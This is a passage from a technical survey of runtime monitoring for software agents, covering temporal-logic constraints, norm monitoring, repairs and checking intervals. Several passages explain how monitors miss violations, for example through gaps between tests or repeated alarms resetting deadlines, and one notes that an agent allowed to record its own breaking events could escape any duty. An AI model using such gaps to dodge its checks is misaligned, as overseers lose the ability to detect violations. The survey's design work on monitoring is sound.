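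An action can also come too early. If the agent opens the cabinet at 9:58 and the authorisation arrives at 10:00, the opening was forbidden, because the test uses only the record before 9:58. A hospital might want to allow this in an emergency, but it would need a different kind of rule, one that requires the agent to obtain authorisation within, say, ten minutes of an emergency opening. The monitor would then need a timer, because it could no longer give a verdict on the opening immediately.

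Early notices are less clear-cut. Suppose the agent sees the temperature rising and calls the pharmacist at 10:19, a minute before the alarm. The definition counts only actions after the trigger, so the agent has to call again by 10:25 even though the pharmacist already knows. The designer could accept notices from a few minutes before the alarm, but then a call about something else might wrongly count, so the notice again has to show what it was about.

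Whether a failed attempt satisfies a duty depends on what counts as the action. Suppose the agent emails the pharmacist at 10:22 and the mail server rejects the message. If the record adds "notify" as soon as the agent sends an email, the duty looks satisfied, but if it adds "notify" only when a confirmation arrives, the duty stays open. *Normative Monitoring* (2011), by Javier Vázquez-Salceda, Frank Dignum and colleagues, includes this link between events and their meaning in the monitor's task. Besides rules about what agents must and must not do, its formalism has rules that connect "brute events" to "institutional facts". In the hospital, one such rule could be that a delivery receipt from the pharmacist's phone counts as a notice.

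Prohibitions should often cover attempts as well as completed actions. If an agent tries to open the cabinet without authorisation and finds it jammed, it has given nobody any medicine, but the hospital would still want to know about the attempt. The hospital should therefore forbid trying to open the cabinet, but require that the notice actually arrives. A record with only one kind of entry per action can't support both rules, because it doesn't distinguish attempts from completed actions.

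Sometimes the agent can't do what the rule requires. Suppose the network is down from 10:19 to 10:30 and the agent has no other way to reach the pharmacist. There is still a violation at 10:25, because the definition refers only to whether the action occurred. The designer could make a network failure a breaking event, but then the monitor would report no problem even though nobody heard about the alarm. It seems better to keep the violation and record the failure next to it, so that people can see that the duty wasn't carried out and that the agent wasn't at fault. If a designer does use a breaking event, the entry should come from the network equipment, because an agent that can record its own breaking events can escape any duty.

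Finally, rules can conflict. A third rule might require the agent to open the cabinet within five minutes of an alarm, so that staff can move medicines into it from the cold store. When the alarm goes off at 10:20, the agent has no valid authorisation, so it breaks the cabinet rule if it opens the cabinet and the new rule if it doesn't. A fresh authorisation would solve the problem, but in this example the only doctor who can give one is away until 11:00, and the monitor has this fact as a further constraint.

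The monitor can now detect the conflict before the agent has broken anything. Tested alone, the cabinet rule is temporarily satisfied for any future opening, and the new rule is temporarily violated until 10:25. Tested together with the doctor's absence, they are permanently violated from 10:20, because no continuation satisfies all of them. The combined test gives five minutes' warning, enough time to choose which rule to break. De Giacomo and colleagues let designers write that choice as a metaconstraint, which tells the agent which rule to satisfy when it can't satisfy both. Their example is medical guidelines for patients who have several illnesses, where one guideline may contradict another and someone who understands the medicine still has to choose between them.

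### Which errors a model of behaviour can detect

The hospital rules are short and quick to write, but for some other agents nobody can write down all the correct behaviour. Scott Wallace, a computer scientist at Washington State University Vancouver, gave the example of TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft to help train human pilots. It should behave as an expert pilot would, but expert pilots can't fully describe what they do.

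*S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) describes a software library for checking agents as they run. Earlier systems listed states that the agent must not enter. Wallace considered such a list adequate when failure is a recognisable state, but not when the error lies in the order of goals and actions. The hospital cabinet is an example of an error of order. "Cabinet open" is the same physical state at 10:03 and 10:06, and only the earlier events make one opening permitted and the other forbidden.

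The difference is smaller in Costantini's design, because her states include the record. A designer can add an update rule under which a revocation removes earlier authorisations from the list of current events. After 10:04 the list contains no authorisation, so a test of the present state is enough to detect the forbidden opening. But this works only for the parts of the past that the designer thought to keep.

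Wallace (2009), in *Behavior Bounding*, went further and did without written rules. He compared runs of an agent with runs of an expert and treated every difference as a possible error. This gives a different list of errors:

- An *omission* is a step that the expert takes and the agent leaves out.
- An *intrusion* is a step that the agent takes and the expert doesn't.
- A *commission*, in Wallace's narrower sense, is a wrong step in place of the right one, such as a pilot calling his wingman when he should have called the command centre.

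An agent with written constraints may do anything that no rule forbids. Wallace's comparison treats any action the expert didn't take as an error until somebody examines it, even if the action is harmless. However, it can reveal errors that no rule-writer foresaw.

Classifying errors as omissions and intrusions can lead to counting one mistake several times. Wallace describes a pilot who calls the control tower after starting to land instead of before. The missing earlier call is an omission, the late call is an intrusion, and the two together form a third error, a misplacement. A written constraint avoids this if it requires only that the call come before the landing. The pilot then makes one error, when the landing starts, and the late call is not an error.

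To compare many runs efficiently, Wallace summarised them in a tree. The top is the overall task, the branches are goals and smaller goals, and the leaves are actions. The tree also stores which steps a goal always needs and which steps always come before others. These constraints start strict and loosen as the tree incorporates more of the expert's runs. If the expert ever reaches a goal without one of its steps, that goal's steps are no longer compulsory. If two steps occur in both orders, the tree no longer constrains their order.

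Each time the tree becomes more permissive, some errors become undetectable. In one of Wallace's tests, the expert reached a goal by the steps A, B, A or by A, B, but never by B, A. The tree has only one place for A. Because A occurred both before and after B, the tree kept no order between them and so accepted an agent that did B, A. A plain comparison of the sequences of goals found the error easily. A written constraint that B must never occur without an earlier A would also find it, as soon as the agent began B.

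Wallace used a correct program as the expert and made faulty copies of it by randomly corrupting its knowledge. He listed the copies' errors by hand and measured what share of them each method found. In a simple grid world where the agent had to fetch an object, the tree did at least as well as comparing sequences of goals and actions in six of seven sets of experiments, all but the one with the B, A error. In a harder environment built on the video game Unreal, the tree found none of the errors in two of six sets. In the other four, only about one in five of the differences it reported was a real error.

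One cause of trouble in the harder environment was actions that the agent takes in response to events, whatever else it is doing. Because such an action appears under a goal in some runs and not in others, all of that goal's steps can become optional in the tree, which then fails to detect when the agent leaves one out. Notifying a pharmacist about an alarm is this kind of action, so a model learned this way would be unreliable for detecting the omission at 10:25. A written rule with a trigger and a deadline detects it easily.

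However, Wallace objected to written rules in his criticism of CLIPS-R, a 1994 system that checked an agent's final state and the order of its actions against constraints supplied by a developer. He argued that detailed constraints are about as hard to get right as the agent's own program and need checking too, while coarse ones may miss errors. He also asked why a developer who can state what correct behaviour requires shouldn't build it into the agent in the first place.

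The hospital rules suggest a partial answer to this objection. They leave out nearly everything the agent has to know, such as how to read the alarm or find the pharmacist's number, so they are far easier to check than its program. A separate constraint can also detect a mistake the developer made when building the same requirements into the program, or a rule the agent has since learned that overrides them. The objection still applies to agents like TacAir-Soar, whose correct behaviour consists of many small choices that nobody can list.

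### Monitoring rules between agents

Researchers who study groups of agents use *norms* to mean rules about what an agent must, may and must not do. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues consider agents that may break their system's norms, and they want enforcement to leave violators worse off. A wrong verdict can therefore punish an agent that complied, which makes it more harmful than a false alarm inside a single agent.

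*Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution* (Meneguzzi, Miles and colleagues, 2009) assigns observation and judgement to different agents. The parties to a contract name observers whom they trust to report events accurately. Other agents, called monitors, use these reports to decide whether each party has kept to its norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues applied this arrangement to aerospace contracts. They say it gives some assurance that a monitor reports a violation if, and only if, one has occurred.

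Ensuring that a violation is reported only if one occurred is much harder for omissions. One trusted observer watching the cabinet can establish that the agent opened it. But observers can establish that the agent did not notify the pharmacist only if they cover every way it could have done so, including telephone, email and a message through a nurse. They also have to see every cancellation. An observer who watches only the telephone would wrongly report a violation if the agent had sent an email.

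Complete coverage may cost too much. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study how to place monitors on a limited budget when each has a cost and can determine only part of what happens. In the hospital, changing the rule may be cheaper than adding observers. If only a message through the hospital's own paging system counts as a notice, one observer on that system can establish that the agent sent none. However, the agent then violates the rule if it reaches the pharmacist by telephone instead.

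## Writing constraints over partly known sequences of events, and repairing violations

The hospital's alarm rule combines a past event, an action with a deadline and an event that cancels the requirement. To put such a rule into an agent's program, a designer needs a notation for all three. Costantini built one on A-ILTL, her version of LTL with time intervals, and added event patterns to specify when a constraint applies. The patterns are useful because designers seldom know in advance which events will reach an agent, or in what order.

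### Operators with a start and an end

In the longer text of *Self-checking Logical Agents*, an invited paper of 2012 that she posted online in 2021, Costantini gives the three main interval operators of A-ILTL these meanings, where $s_j$ is the $j$-th state of the run:

$$F_{m,n}\varphi \iff \exists j\,(m\le j\le n)\ \ s_j\models\varphi$$

$$G_{m,n}\varphi \iff \forall j\,(m\le j\le n)\ \ s_j\models\varphi$$

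$$N_{m,n}\varphi \iff \neg\exists j\,(m\le j\le n)\ \ s_j\models\varphi$$

They mean "eventually", "always" and "never" between $m$ and $n$. A stricter version of "always" also requires $\varphi$ to be false in every state before $m$ and in the state right after $n$. This would suit a shop door that must be unlocked during opening hours and locked before and just after them.

In the definitions, $m$ and $n$ are state numbers, but designers write clock times. States advance only when events occur, so there may be no state at exactly 8:00. In that case, Costantini uses a neighbouring state.

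In a DALI program, a constraint has the form

$$OP(m,n;k)\ \varphi$$

where $OP$ is a word such as EVENTUALLY, ALWAYS or NEVER, and $k$ is the checking interval. If the designer omits $n$, the requirement has no end. One of Costantini's examples is an agent that keeps an office between 19 and 21 degrees during working hours and tests the temperature every ten minutes:

$$\text{ALWAYS}(8{:}00,\,17{:}00;\,10\text{ min})\ \ 19\le \text{temperature}\le 21$$

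When a test fails, the agent adjusts the temperature with whichever energy source is cheapest at that moment.

The condition $\varphi$ must be a list of simple conditions joined by "and", and must contain no unknown values when the agent tests it. A second part, the *context*, supplies those values. For example, Costantini describes an agent that runs a bank's cash machine and expects each customer to leave the room within five minutes. The context looks up the time $T$ at which the customer entered and adds five minutes to get the deadline. The agent then tests for an exit between $T$ and the deadline.

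The forerunner of A-ILTL, which Costantini and colleagues published in 2009, did not ban nesting, the placing of one interval operator inside another. In the 2012 text, an interval operator can still appear inside an ordinary LTL operator, but the 2024 paper rules out nesting altogether. Nesting can't occur in programs, because a list of simple conditions can't contain a second operator. Costantini introduced the ban because nested intervals interact, so the logic would have to reason about whole intervals instead of single instants.

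### The four parts of an evolutionary expression

An *evolutionary expression* is a constraint with patterns of events attached. In Costantini's 2013 summary it has the form

$$S^{P} : \tau \ ::: \ S^{F} \ :::: \ J$$

One of her examples concerns a car that should work for six months after a check-up.

| Part | What it contains | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| $S^P$ | past events that start the test | a check-up at time $T$ |
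| $\tau$ | the property that should hold | the car works from $T$ until six months later |
| $S^F$ | events that may follow without affecting the requirement | long trips |
| $J$ | breaking events, which end the requirement | an accident |

The 2010 version by Costantini and colleagues had only the first three parts, and the agent stopped testing $\tau$ after the last expected event. In the later versions, the requirement ends when the time interval does, though breaking events can end it sooner.

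The patterns borrow their notation from regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. In the 2012 text, $E^*$ means any number of occurrences of $E$, including none, and $E^+$ means at least one. A comma between two events leaves their order open. A double dot ($\bullet\bullet$) puts one event before another with anything in between, while a single dot allows nothing in between. The letter $X$ stands for an unknown event. The pattern

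$$\text{order}^+ \bullet\bullet \ \text{payment},\ \text{address} \bullet X \bullet \text{dispatch}$$

therefore describes one or more orders, later a payment and an address in either order, then exactly one event of any kind, and then a dispatch.

These patterns handle events that a designer cannot predict, but they assume that the agent records every event that happens. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, consider a monitor that receives messages late or not at all. An event missing from its record may be the one that decides the verdict. A wildcard doesn't help there, because it stands for an event whose identity doesn't matter.

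The third part of an expression lists expected events that, by definition, don't change the requirement. Costantini presents it as an addition to the event calculus, an older logical system for reasoning about what events start and stop. In that system the check-up would start the guarantee and the accident would end it. Her expression also states that long trips should not end it. A monitor would treat an unlisted event the same way, so the list mainly tells readers which events the designer considered and decided not to accept as an excuse.

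### When an expression holds, is violated or is broken

If the record matches the patterns of past and expected events and contains no breaking event, an expression holds when $\tau$ is true and is violated when $\tau$ is false. If a breaking event has occurred, the agent no longer has to satisfy $\tau$, and the expression counts as holding.

In the 2024 paper, Costantini calls an expression *broken* as soon as a breaking event occurs. In the 2012 text, $\tau$ must also be false.

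| Breaking event in the record? | Is $\tau$ true? | 2012 text | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | holds | holds |
| no | no | violated | violated |
| yes | yes | holds | holds, broken |
| yes | no | holds, broken | holds, broken |

The third line affects what the agent does, because a broken constraint can have its own repair. If the car has a minor accident but still works, the agent contacts the insurance company under the 2024 definition but does nothing under the 2012 one.

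The papers also differ on what counts as matching a pattern. In the 2013 summary, Costantini requires every event in the pattern to have occurred. If the designer expects "one or more long trips" and the car fails before its first trip, the record doesn't match yet, so the failure isn't a violation. She avoids this problem in that paper by writing "zero or more". In 2024 Costantini also accepts a record that contains only the beginning of the pattern, or none of its events, so the failure is a violation with either wording.

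If expected events arrive in the wrong order, such as a delivery recorded before the collection that should precede it, the record matches under neither definition. If no breaking event occurs, the expression neither holds nor is violated, so a monitor that reports only violations would report nothing. A designer who cares about the order should therefore write it as a separate constraint.

Old breaking events are also a problem, because the formal test checks for any breaking event in the record, although the accompanying text describes breaking events as lying in the future. Taken literally, the test would let an accident two years ago cancel the guarantee from a check-up last week. The hospital alarm rule avoided this mistake by counting only cancellations after the alarm. A designer can likewise compare time-stamps and count only accidents after the check-up.

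### Moving an expected event to the past

As the run continues, expected events become past events. Costantini and colleagues showed in 2010 how a monitor can take account of this without starting the test again. Let $E_1,\ldots,E_n$ be the past events and $F_1,\ldots,F_m$ the expected ones. If the expression holds now, and $\tau$ is still true after $F_1$ occurs, then

$$\{E_1,\ldots,E_n\}\ \tau : \{F_1,\ldots,F_m\} \ \equiv\ \{E_1,\ldots,E_n,F_1\}\ \tau : \{F_2,\ldots,F_m\}$$

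Suppose an agent has received a supply of some resource and expects to consume from it twice, and the stock must never fall below a threshold. If enough stock remains after the first consumption, the monitor can move that event to the left side and continue with one expected consumption. Otherwise, the constraint is violated and the equivalence doesn't apply.

In the 2012 text, Costantini removes an event from its pattern after it occurs instead of moving it, since the record already contains the event. Either way, the designer must be careful with repeated events. If the agent may consume the resource any number of times, the consumption event has to stay in the pattern after it first occurs, because it may occur again.

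### What the ban on nesting costs

Some of what the ban rules out would be useless anyway. Because $F_{m,n}$ has fixed endpoints, it has the same truth value at every state. Putting it inside another interval operator therefore changes nothing:

$$G_{a,b}\,F_{m,n}\varphi \ \equiv\ F_{m,n}\varphi$$

The main loss is that constraints can no longer have an inner interval that moves with the outer one. For example, in "During the night shift, every alarm must lead to a notice within five minutes", the five minutes restart at each alarm.

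For rules of this kind, the past events in an evolutionary expression do the work of the outer operator:

$$\text{alarm}:T \ :\ \text{EVENTUALLY}(T,\,T+5\text{ min})\ \text{notice}\ ::::\ \text{cancellation}$$

The alarm supplies the starting time, so the test needs no operator around it. A designer can also chain expressions, with one requiring a delivery after an order and another requiring an invoice after the delivery.

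Repeated triggers can hide violations, because Costantini takes a reference to a past event to mean its most recent occurrence. If an alarm goes off every four minutes and nobody responds, each new alarm moves $T$ forward, so the five-minute deadline never passes and the agent records no violation. To avoid this, the designer has to make the alarms distinct, for example by numbering them, so that a new alarm doesn't replace an unanswered one.

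The substitution works for rules about *every* event of a certain kind, but not for rules that require *some* suitable period to exist, such as "at some point tonight, the freezer must stay below −20 degrees for two hours". Starting a test whenever the temperature falls below −20 would impose a much stricter rule, that every such fall must lead to two cold hours. Instead, the agent's ordinary program can measure the cold periods and record an event when one reaches two hours. The constraint then needs only EVENTUALLY and the name of that event. But the measuring now happens in the object layer, so the constraint check relies on the program's measurements even if they are wrong.

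Other researchers also limit their languages to make monitoring feasible. Pedro, Pereira and colleagues note in *Monitoring for a decidable fragment of MTLD* that temporal logics for real-time systems are traditionally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every question about their formulas. They therefore monitor a restricted part of such a logic that can still express how long a condition lasts. Basin and colleagues use an extension of metric temporal logic, a real-time logic, that can also compare data values. Costantini chose not to start from metric temporal logics because most of them assume continuous time and their formal properties are sensitive to small changes in the definitions. As a result, her own treatment of time is limited, and in 2024 she still listed real time and deadlines as future work.

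### A battery that should last six hours

Costantini's example of a cleaning and delivery robot uses all four parts of an expression. After a recharge at time $T$, the charge should stay above a low level for six hours:

$$\text{recharge}:T \ :\ \text{ALWAYS}(T,\,T+6\text{ h})\ \text{charge}>\text{low}\ :::\ \text{normal use}^*\ ::::\ \text{extensive use}^*$$

Normal use includes moving around, cleaning up rubbish and delivering packages. An example of extensive use is drying the floor after a pipe bursts. If the charge becomes low, the robot first stops what it is doing. What happens next depends on whether the constraint is violated or broken. Costantini calls the two responses countermeasures and writes them after the expression, separated by bars:

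$$\text{expression}\ \mid\ \text{alert the user to a possible fault}\ \parallel\ \text{recharge}$$

If the robot recharges at 8:00, these are the possible outcomes.

| Before 14:00 | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| normal use, charge never low | holds | none |
| normal use, charge low at 11:30 | violated | stop and alert the user |
| flood at 10:00, charge low at 11:30 | broken | stop and go to recharge |
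| flood at 10:00, charge never low | holds (2012), broken (2024) | none (2012), recharge (2024) |

Separate responses make sense because a low charge can have different causes. It is expected after a flood, but after ordinary work it suggests a fault in the battery or the recharge station, and driving back to a faulty station wouldn't help.

This needs more detail before a robot could use it. "Stop" must mean stopping the task, since the robot still has to drive to the station, and the low level must leave enough charge for the journey. Breaking events can also hide a fault. If the robot does one minute of heavy work at 8:05 and its battery is nearly empty at 8:30, the heavy work counts as a breaking event, so the robot recharges without reporting a possible battery fault. A better breaking event would be heavy use that lasted long enough to explain the low charge.

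A companion rule is meant to make the robot recharge when more than six hours have passed since it last did so. Costantini writes it as ALWAYS, then the condition that more than six hours have passed, then the goal of recharging. But under her definition, the reaction runs when the condition *fails*. Read literally, the rule would make the robot recharge during the first six hours and then stop. Replacing ALWAYS with NEVER gives the behaviour she describes. The mistake supports Wallace's objection that constraints need checking too, though it is easy to find in a rule this short.

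### Blocking an action before the stock runs low

The resource example has a simpler structure. After a supply of resource $r$, the stock $V$ must never fall below a threshold $th$, however often the agent consumes some quantity $Q$:

$$\text{supply}^+(r) \ :\ \text{NEVER}\ (V<th)\ :::\ \text{consume}^+(r,Q)$$

Costantini and colleagues proposed two repairs in 2010. If the stock is below the threshold, *prevent* stops all consumption. If it is only approaching the threshold, *allow* permits consumption in small quantities. Both act as extra preconditions on every action. In the 2024 version, Costantini calls the first repair *block*.

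Whether these repairs keep the stock above the threshold depends on the amounts involved. Suppose the threshold is 10, the stock is 16, and the agent consumes 8. Nothing prevents this action, because the stock is above 10 when the agent acts. The stock then falls to 8, which violates the constraint, and the agent blocks further consumption. The block keeps the shortfall from growing but doesn't end it. Ending it would take new supply, and the example has no rule that orders more or lifts the block afterwards.

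The softer repair uses a safety margin $f$. When the stock falls below $th+f$, the agent may take only small amounts. With a margin of 5, the cap applies below 15. A stock of 16 is above that, so the agent can still take 8. If $c$ is the largest amount that the agent can take at once, the margin must satisfy

$$th+f-c\ \ge\ th, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f\ge c$$

If the largest consumption is 8, the cap therefore has to apply below 18, so that an agent at 16 can't take 8. A fixed cap alone isn't enough. With a cap of 3, the stock can still go from 16 to 13, 10 and then 7, which is below the threshold of 10. The designer also has to block all consumption below 13, the threshold plus the cap, so that the agent stops at 10.

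A cap that depends on the stock is simpler:

$$Q\ \le\ V-th$$

With 16 in stock, the agent may take at most 6. The table compares the rules for an agent that starts with 16 and takes 8, or as much as the rule permits if that is less.

| Rule | Stock after each consumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| block below 10 | 8 | violated |
| cap of 3 below 15, block below 10 | 8 | violated |
| cap of 3 below 18, block below 10 | 13, 10, 7 | violated |
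| cap of 3 below 18, block below 13 | 13, 10 | holds |
| cap of $V-10$ | 10 | holds |

The last rule needs no margin and lets the agent use everything above the threshold. Under the previous rule, an agent with a stock of 12 could take nothing, even though taking 2 would do no harm. But the last rule is safe only if the agent tests it immediately before each consumption, using the current stock level. If two agents draw on the same stock and both read 16, each may take 6, which leaves 4.

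An agent that tests the stock only at intervals needs a margin that covers everything it can consume between two tests. If it can take 8 three times between tests, the margin must be 24, and restrictions must begin below 34. Costantini recognised that the stock might fall too low between tests and recommended testing more often or setting a higher, precautionary threshold.

Costantini's cash machine example combines a test before each action with a constraint over time. Before each payment, the agent tests whether the machine holds at least the sum requested. If it doesn't, the customer sees an error message. A separate constraint requires the machine's cash to stay above a minimum for eight hours after someone fills the machine. If that constraint is violated, the agent refills the machine and reconsiders the standard fill amount, which was evidently too small. If a robbery caused the violation,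 the agent calls the police. The payment test works even when the agent hasn't yet noticed that the cash is below the minimum.

### Rules that permit or block a single action

Costantini uses two kinds of rule, *solve* and *solve_not*, to test each action just before it happens. Both are metarules, or rules about the agent's own goals and actions. Whenever the agent attempts an action $A$, the interpreter pauses and checks for rules about $A$. The conditions of a solve rule must succeed, and those of a solve_not rule must fail. An action with neither kind of rule goes ahead as usual.

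For a self-driving car, a solve rule could permit acceleration only below the speed limit for the current context, such as a town or a motorway. The rule can also account for the agent's role, since an ambulance may exceed the limit in an emergency. A solve_not rule could block acceleration near roadworks, and it overrides the solve rule if both succeed.

The formal semantics that Costantini outlines doesn't quite match this description. It contains the conditions

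$$A\leftarrow \text{solve}(A) \qquad\qquad \neg A\leftarrow \text{solve\_not}(A)$$

(leaving out her notation for the name of an action). The first condition makes a successful solve rule *sufficient* for $A$, whereas in the description it is only *necessary*. If both rules succeed, the conditions contradict each other, whereas in the description the block prevails. An implementation should follow the description.

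With a solve_not rule, a designer can write the cap on consumption directly:

$$\text{solve\_not}(\text{consume}(r,Q))\ \leftarrow\ \text{quantity}(r,V),\ V-Q<10$$

When the agent tries to take 8 from a stock of 16, the rule calculates that 8 would remain, which is below 10, and blocks the action. A request for 6 would leave exactly 10, so it goes ahead. Unlike the first repair, this rule tests the stock as it would be after the action. Costantini and colleagues had already suggested in 2009 that an agent could test constraints in advance, such as their rule against dropping unachieved goals.

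To test an action in advance, the agent must know what the action will do. This is easy for subtraction but harder for sending a robot into a corridor, where the battery charge the robot uses depends on what it meets there. For such actions, the designer has to go back to using a margin based on a cautious estimate of the worst case.

### Why blocking cannot cure an omission

A block can only remove actions from a run, so it can preserve "never between $m$ and $n$" but cannot supply the action that "eventually between $m$ and $n$" requires. At best, a block helps indirectly by stopping other work so that the agent has time for the required action.

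Blocks can even cause omissions. Suppose the agent with 16 units in stock has promised a customer 8 units by noon. The solve_not rule stops the delivery to protect the reserve, the interpreter goes on to the agent's next goal or action, and the agent misses the noon deadline. A designer who adds a block should look for duties that depend on the same action and decide in advance what the agent should do instead, such as ordering more stock, or delivering 6 units and telling the customer about the other 2.

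Costantini gives a rule by which the agent retries a goal that is still possible, has not timed out and has not been achieved, either by resuming a suspended plan or by making a new one. The designer can add a precondition, such as having enough resources to try again. The rule also needs a condition that no plan for the goal is already under way, or the agent would restart a good plan at every test.

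In another example, a traffic jam blocks an ambulance on its way to an accident. The constraint is that the rescue must never arrive late, but the jam is a breaking event, so a late rescue would not count as a violation. That would not help the injured person, so Costantini adds a third kind of countermeasure, which tries to stop a potential breaking event from defeating the purpose of the constraint. Here, the agent sends a helicopter or a boat, whichever can get there faster.

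Once the deadline has passed, a repair can only limit the consequences. If a customer hasn't left the cash-machine room after five minutes, the agent in Costantini's example alerts a human operator. It can't make the customer leave or determine whether the person is ill or just slow. In the diet example, someone who hasn't lost five kilograms by 10 June starts a stricter diet that lasts until 30 June. The rule can also include an *improvement*, an action to take if the goal is met. In this example, the person returns to a normal diet.

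The agent may also fail to carry out a repair. If the operator's telephone is out of order, the alert fails too, and the original constraint doesn't detect this second failure. Costantini and colleagues allowed a repair to add new constraints to the agent's program, and these could detect such failures. When the hospital agent misses its deadline at 10:25, it could call the ward manager as its repair and add a constraint that the manager must confirm by 10:30. If no confirmation arrives, the monitor reports a new violation.

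## Checking without stopping the agent: timing and cost

Costantini and her co-authors want an agent to check itself without stopping. This could mean that nobody has to take the agent offline for testing, that it keeps working during each check, or that it carries on after a violation.

The method is meant only to keep the agent in service. In the 2024 paper, Costantini writes that an agent "suspends its current activities" to inspect itself, so each check briefly pauses its work. The designer decides what happens after a violation. Costantini favours repairs, but a designer could choose a shutdown as the repair.

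A monitor that runs as a separate program can avoid most of the pause. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes two ways to monitor Java programs. The monitor can run in parallel with the program, possibly on another computer, and receive its events, or the checks can be part of the program's own code. Inline checks slow the program down, but they can raise an error at the exact point of the violation, so the program can recover before it does anything else. A parallel monitor may detect a forbidden action only after the program has continued.

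Logging events and checking them after the run adds the least overhead. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) calls this offline monitoring, and notes that it adds little overhead beyond the logging but detects violations only once the system has stopped. It would therefore never detect violations by an agent that runs indefinitely.

### Checking at every event or at intervals

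In Costantini's approach, the solve and solve_not rules run whenever the agent attempts the action they concern, while the constraints over time run at intervals. The default interval is ten minutes, and the designer can set a different one for each constraint. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini also lets the designer give some constraints priority over others.

A monitor that runs at every event processes everything in the record, but its workload rises and falls with the events. In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister point out that events often come in bursts, so checks pile up when the program is busiest and can make it miss its deadlines. They designed a monitor that runs at fixed intervals instead. Its workload is predictable, but it can miss a change that is reversed before the next check.

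Costantini's office agent, which tests the temperature every ten minutes, shows how likely this is. Suppose the temperature falls below 19 degrees for two minutes. If the shortfall lasts $L$ minutes, the checking interval is $k$ minutes and the shortfall is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a test falls within it is

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{L}{k}\right)=\frac{2}{10}=\frac{1}{5}$$

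The agent therefore detects one such shortfall in five. The table shows what shorter intervals would achieve over the office day, from 8:00 to 17:00.

| Checking interval | Tests per day | Chance of detecting a two-minute shortfall | Longest delay in finding a recorded forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 55 | 20% | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 109 | 40% | 5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 271 | 100% | 2 minutes |

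Without a random start, an agent can repeatedly miss an event that happens on a regular schedule. If deliveries let cold air in from two to four minutes past every hour, an agent that tests at 9:00, 9:10 and so on will never detect it. Varying the test times slightly would prevent this.

A forbidden action is easier to find because it leaves an entry in the record. If the hospital agent opens the medicine cabinet without authorisation at 10:06, a test at 10:10 finds the entry even if the cabinet is closed again by then. The average delay is half the checking interval. The constraint has to cover past openings, because a test of whether the cabinet is open *now* would miss this one. The entry also has to stay in the record until the next test. The agent can only respond to the opening, not prevent it, and it might open the cabinet again before the test.

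An agent that tests at intervals also detects omissions late. If the pharmacist hears nothing by the 10:25 deadline, an agent that tests every ten minutes finds the violation at 10:30, five minutes later than an agent with a timer set for the deadline.

In Costantini's formal definition, the checking interval affects what counts as a violation, not only whether it is detected. She models an interval of $k$ by keeping only every $k$-th state of the run and evaluating the constraint on those. (Here $k$ counts states, although in programs it is a length of time.) If something that must never happen occurs only between two tested states, it does not count as a violation. An "eventually" constraint can count as violated even though the requirement was met, for example when a tank must be full at some point before noon and is full only between two tests. A designer who means "never" or "eventually"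 literally therefore has to make sure that no relevant change falls between the tested states.

For ordinary programs, Bonakdarpour and colleagues calculate the longest a monitor can wait between checks without missing a change. They trace all the paths through the program and find the shortest time between two instructions that change a monitored variable. In their small example, two consecutive instructions each change a monitored variable, so the monitor would have to wake up after a single instruction.

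To lengthen the interval, they have the program store some of its changes in a history, which the monitor reads when it wakes up. Storing more changes uses more memory but allows fewer interruptions. Finding the best balance is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, so they use an optimisation program to find the balance before the monitored program runs. In their tests on programs for real-time systems, the extra memory was negligible, and some programs ran faster than with a monitor that responded to every event.

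A self-checking agent already has such a history in its record. If the thermometer adds an entry whenever the temperature leaves or re-enters the permitted range, the two-minute shortfall stays in the record and the agent can find it at the next ten-minute test. The thermometer still has to measure often, but the agent doesn't have to test all its constraints each time. However, the agent can't calculate a safe interval as Bonakdarpour and colleagues do. They know which instructions can change a variable and how quickly those instructions can follow each other, but nobody can calculate the shortest time between two visitors at a door.

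### Updating a verdict without rereading the record

The simplest monitor rereads the whole record after every new event, so its total work grows much faster than the record. After $n$ events it has read $n(n+1)/2$ entries, which is about 50 million for a record of 10,000.

Constraints about the past don't require this. Havelund and Roşu update a "since" formula from its previous value, as Bollig's agents do. Let $V_i$ be the value of "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" at event $i$, and let $\varphi_i$ and $\psi_i$ be the values of the two conditions at that event. Then

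$$V_1=\psi_1 \qquad\qquad V_i=\psi_i\vee(\varphi_i\wedge V_{i-1})$$

For the medicine cabinet, $\psi$ is "this event is an authorisation" and $\varphi$ is "this event is not a revocation". $V$ is then true as long as there is an authorisation that nobody has revoked. This leaves out the ten-minute limit for now.

| Event | $\psi_i$: authorisation? | $\varphi_i$: not a revocation? | $V_{i-1}$ | $V_i$ |
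|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 authorise | true | true | none | true |
| 10:03 open | false | true | true | true |
| 10:04 revoke | false | false | true | false |
| 10:06 open | false | true | false | false |
| 10:08 authorise | true | true | false | true |

The constraint requires $V$ to be true at every opening. $V$ is true at 10:03 and false at 10:06, so the monitor reports the second opening as a violation. To do this, the monitor needs only the value $V_{i-1}$, not any earlier entry.

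Longer formulas work the same way. Havelund and Roşu give each part of a formula one bit for its present value and one for its previous value. At each event, the monitor works out the present values, starting with the smallest parts, and then copies them over the previous ones. This takes two bits per part, however long the run, so their example formula, which has nine parts, needs 18 bits. They also note that the monitor only has to store one bit per temporal operator between events, which reduces the example to three bits.

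The time per event also stays constant. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) reports this pattern in measurements of a different monitor, whose total running time grew in proportion to the number of events. According to Havelund and Roşu, the slowest part is checking whether the basic conditions are true. For an agent, this might mean reading a sensor or querying a database, which takes far longer than combining a few bits.

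The equation is correct only if the monitor processes every event in order. A monitor that runs every ten minutes must process all the entries added since the last test. If it skipped the revocation at 10:04, $V$ would still be true at 10:06 and the forbidden opening would look permitted. Longer intervals therefore don't reduce the number of updates, but they let the agent postpone them until it is less busy.

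### Why time windows need more memory

Under the real cabinet rule, an authorisation is valid only if it is at most ten minutes old. The bit $V$ isn't enough to check this, because it doesn't store the authorisation's age.

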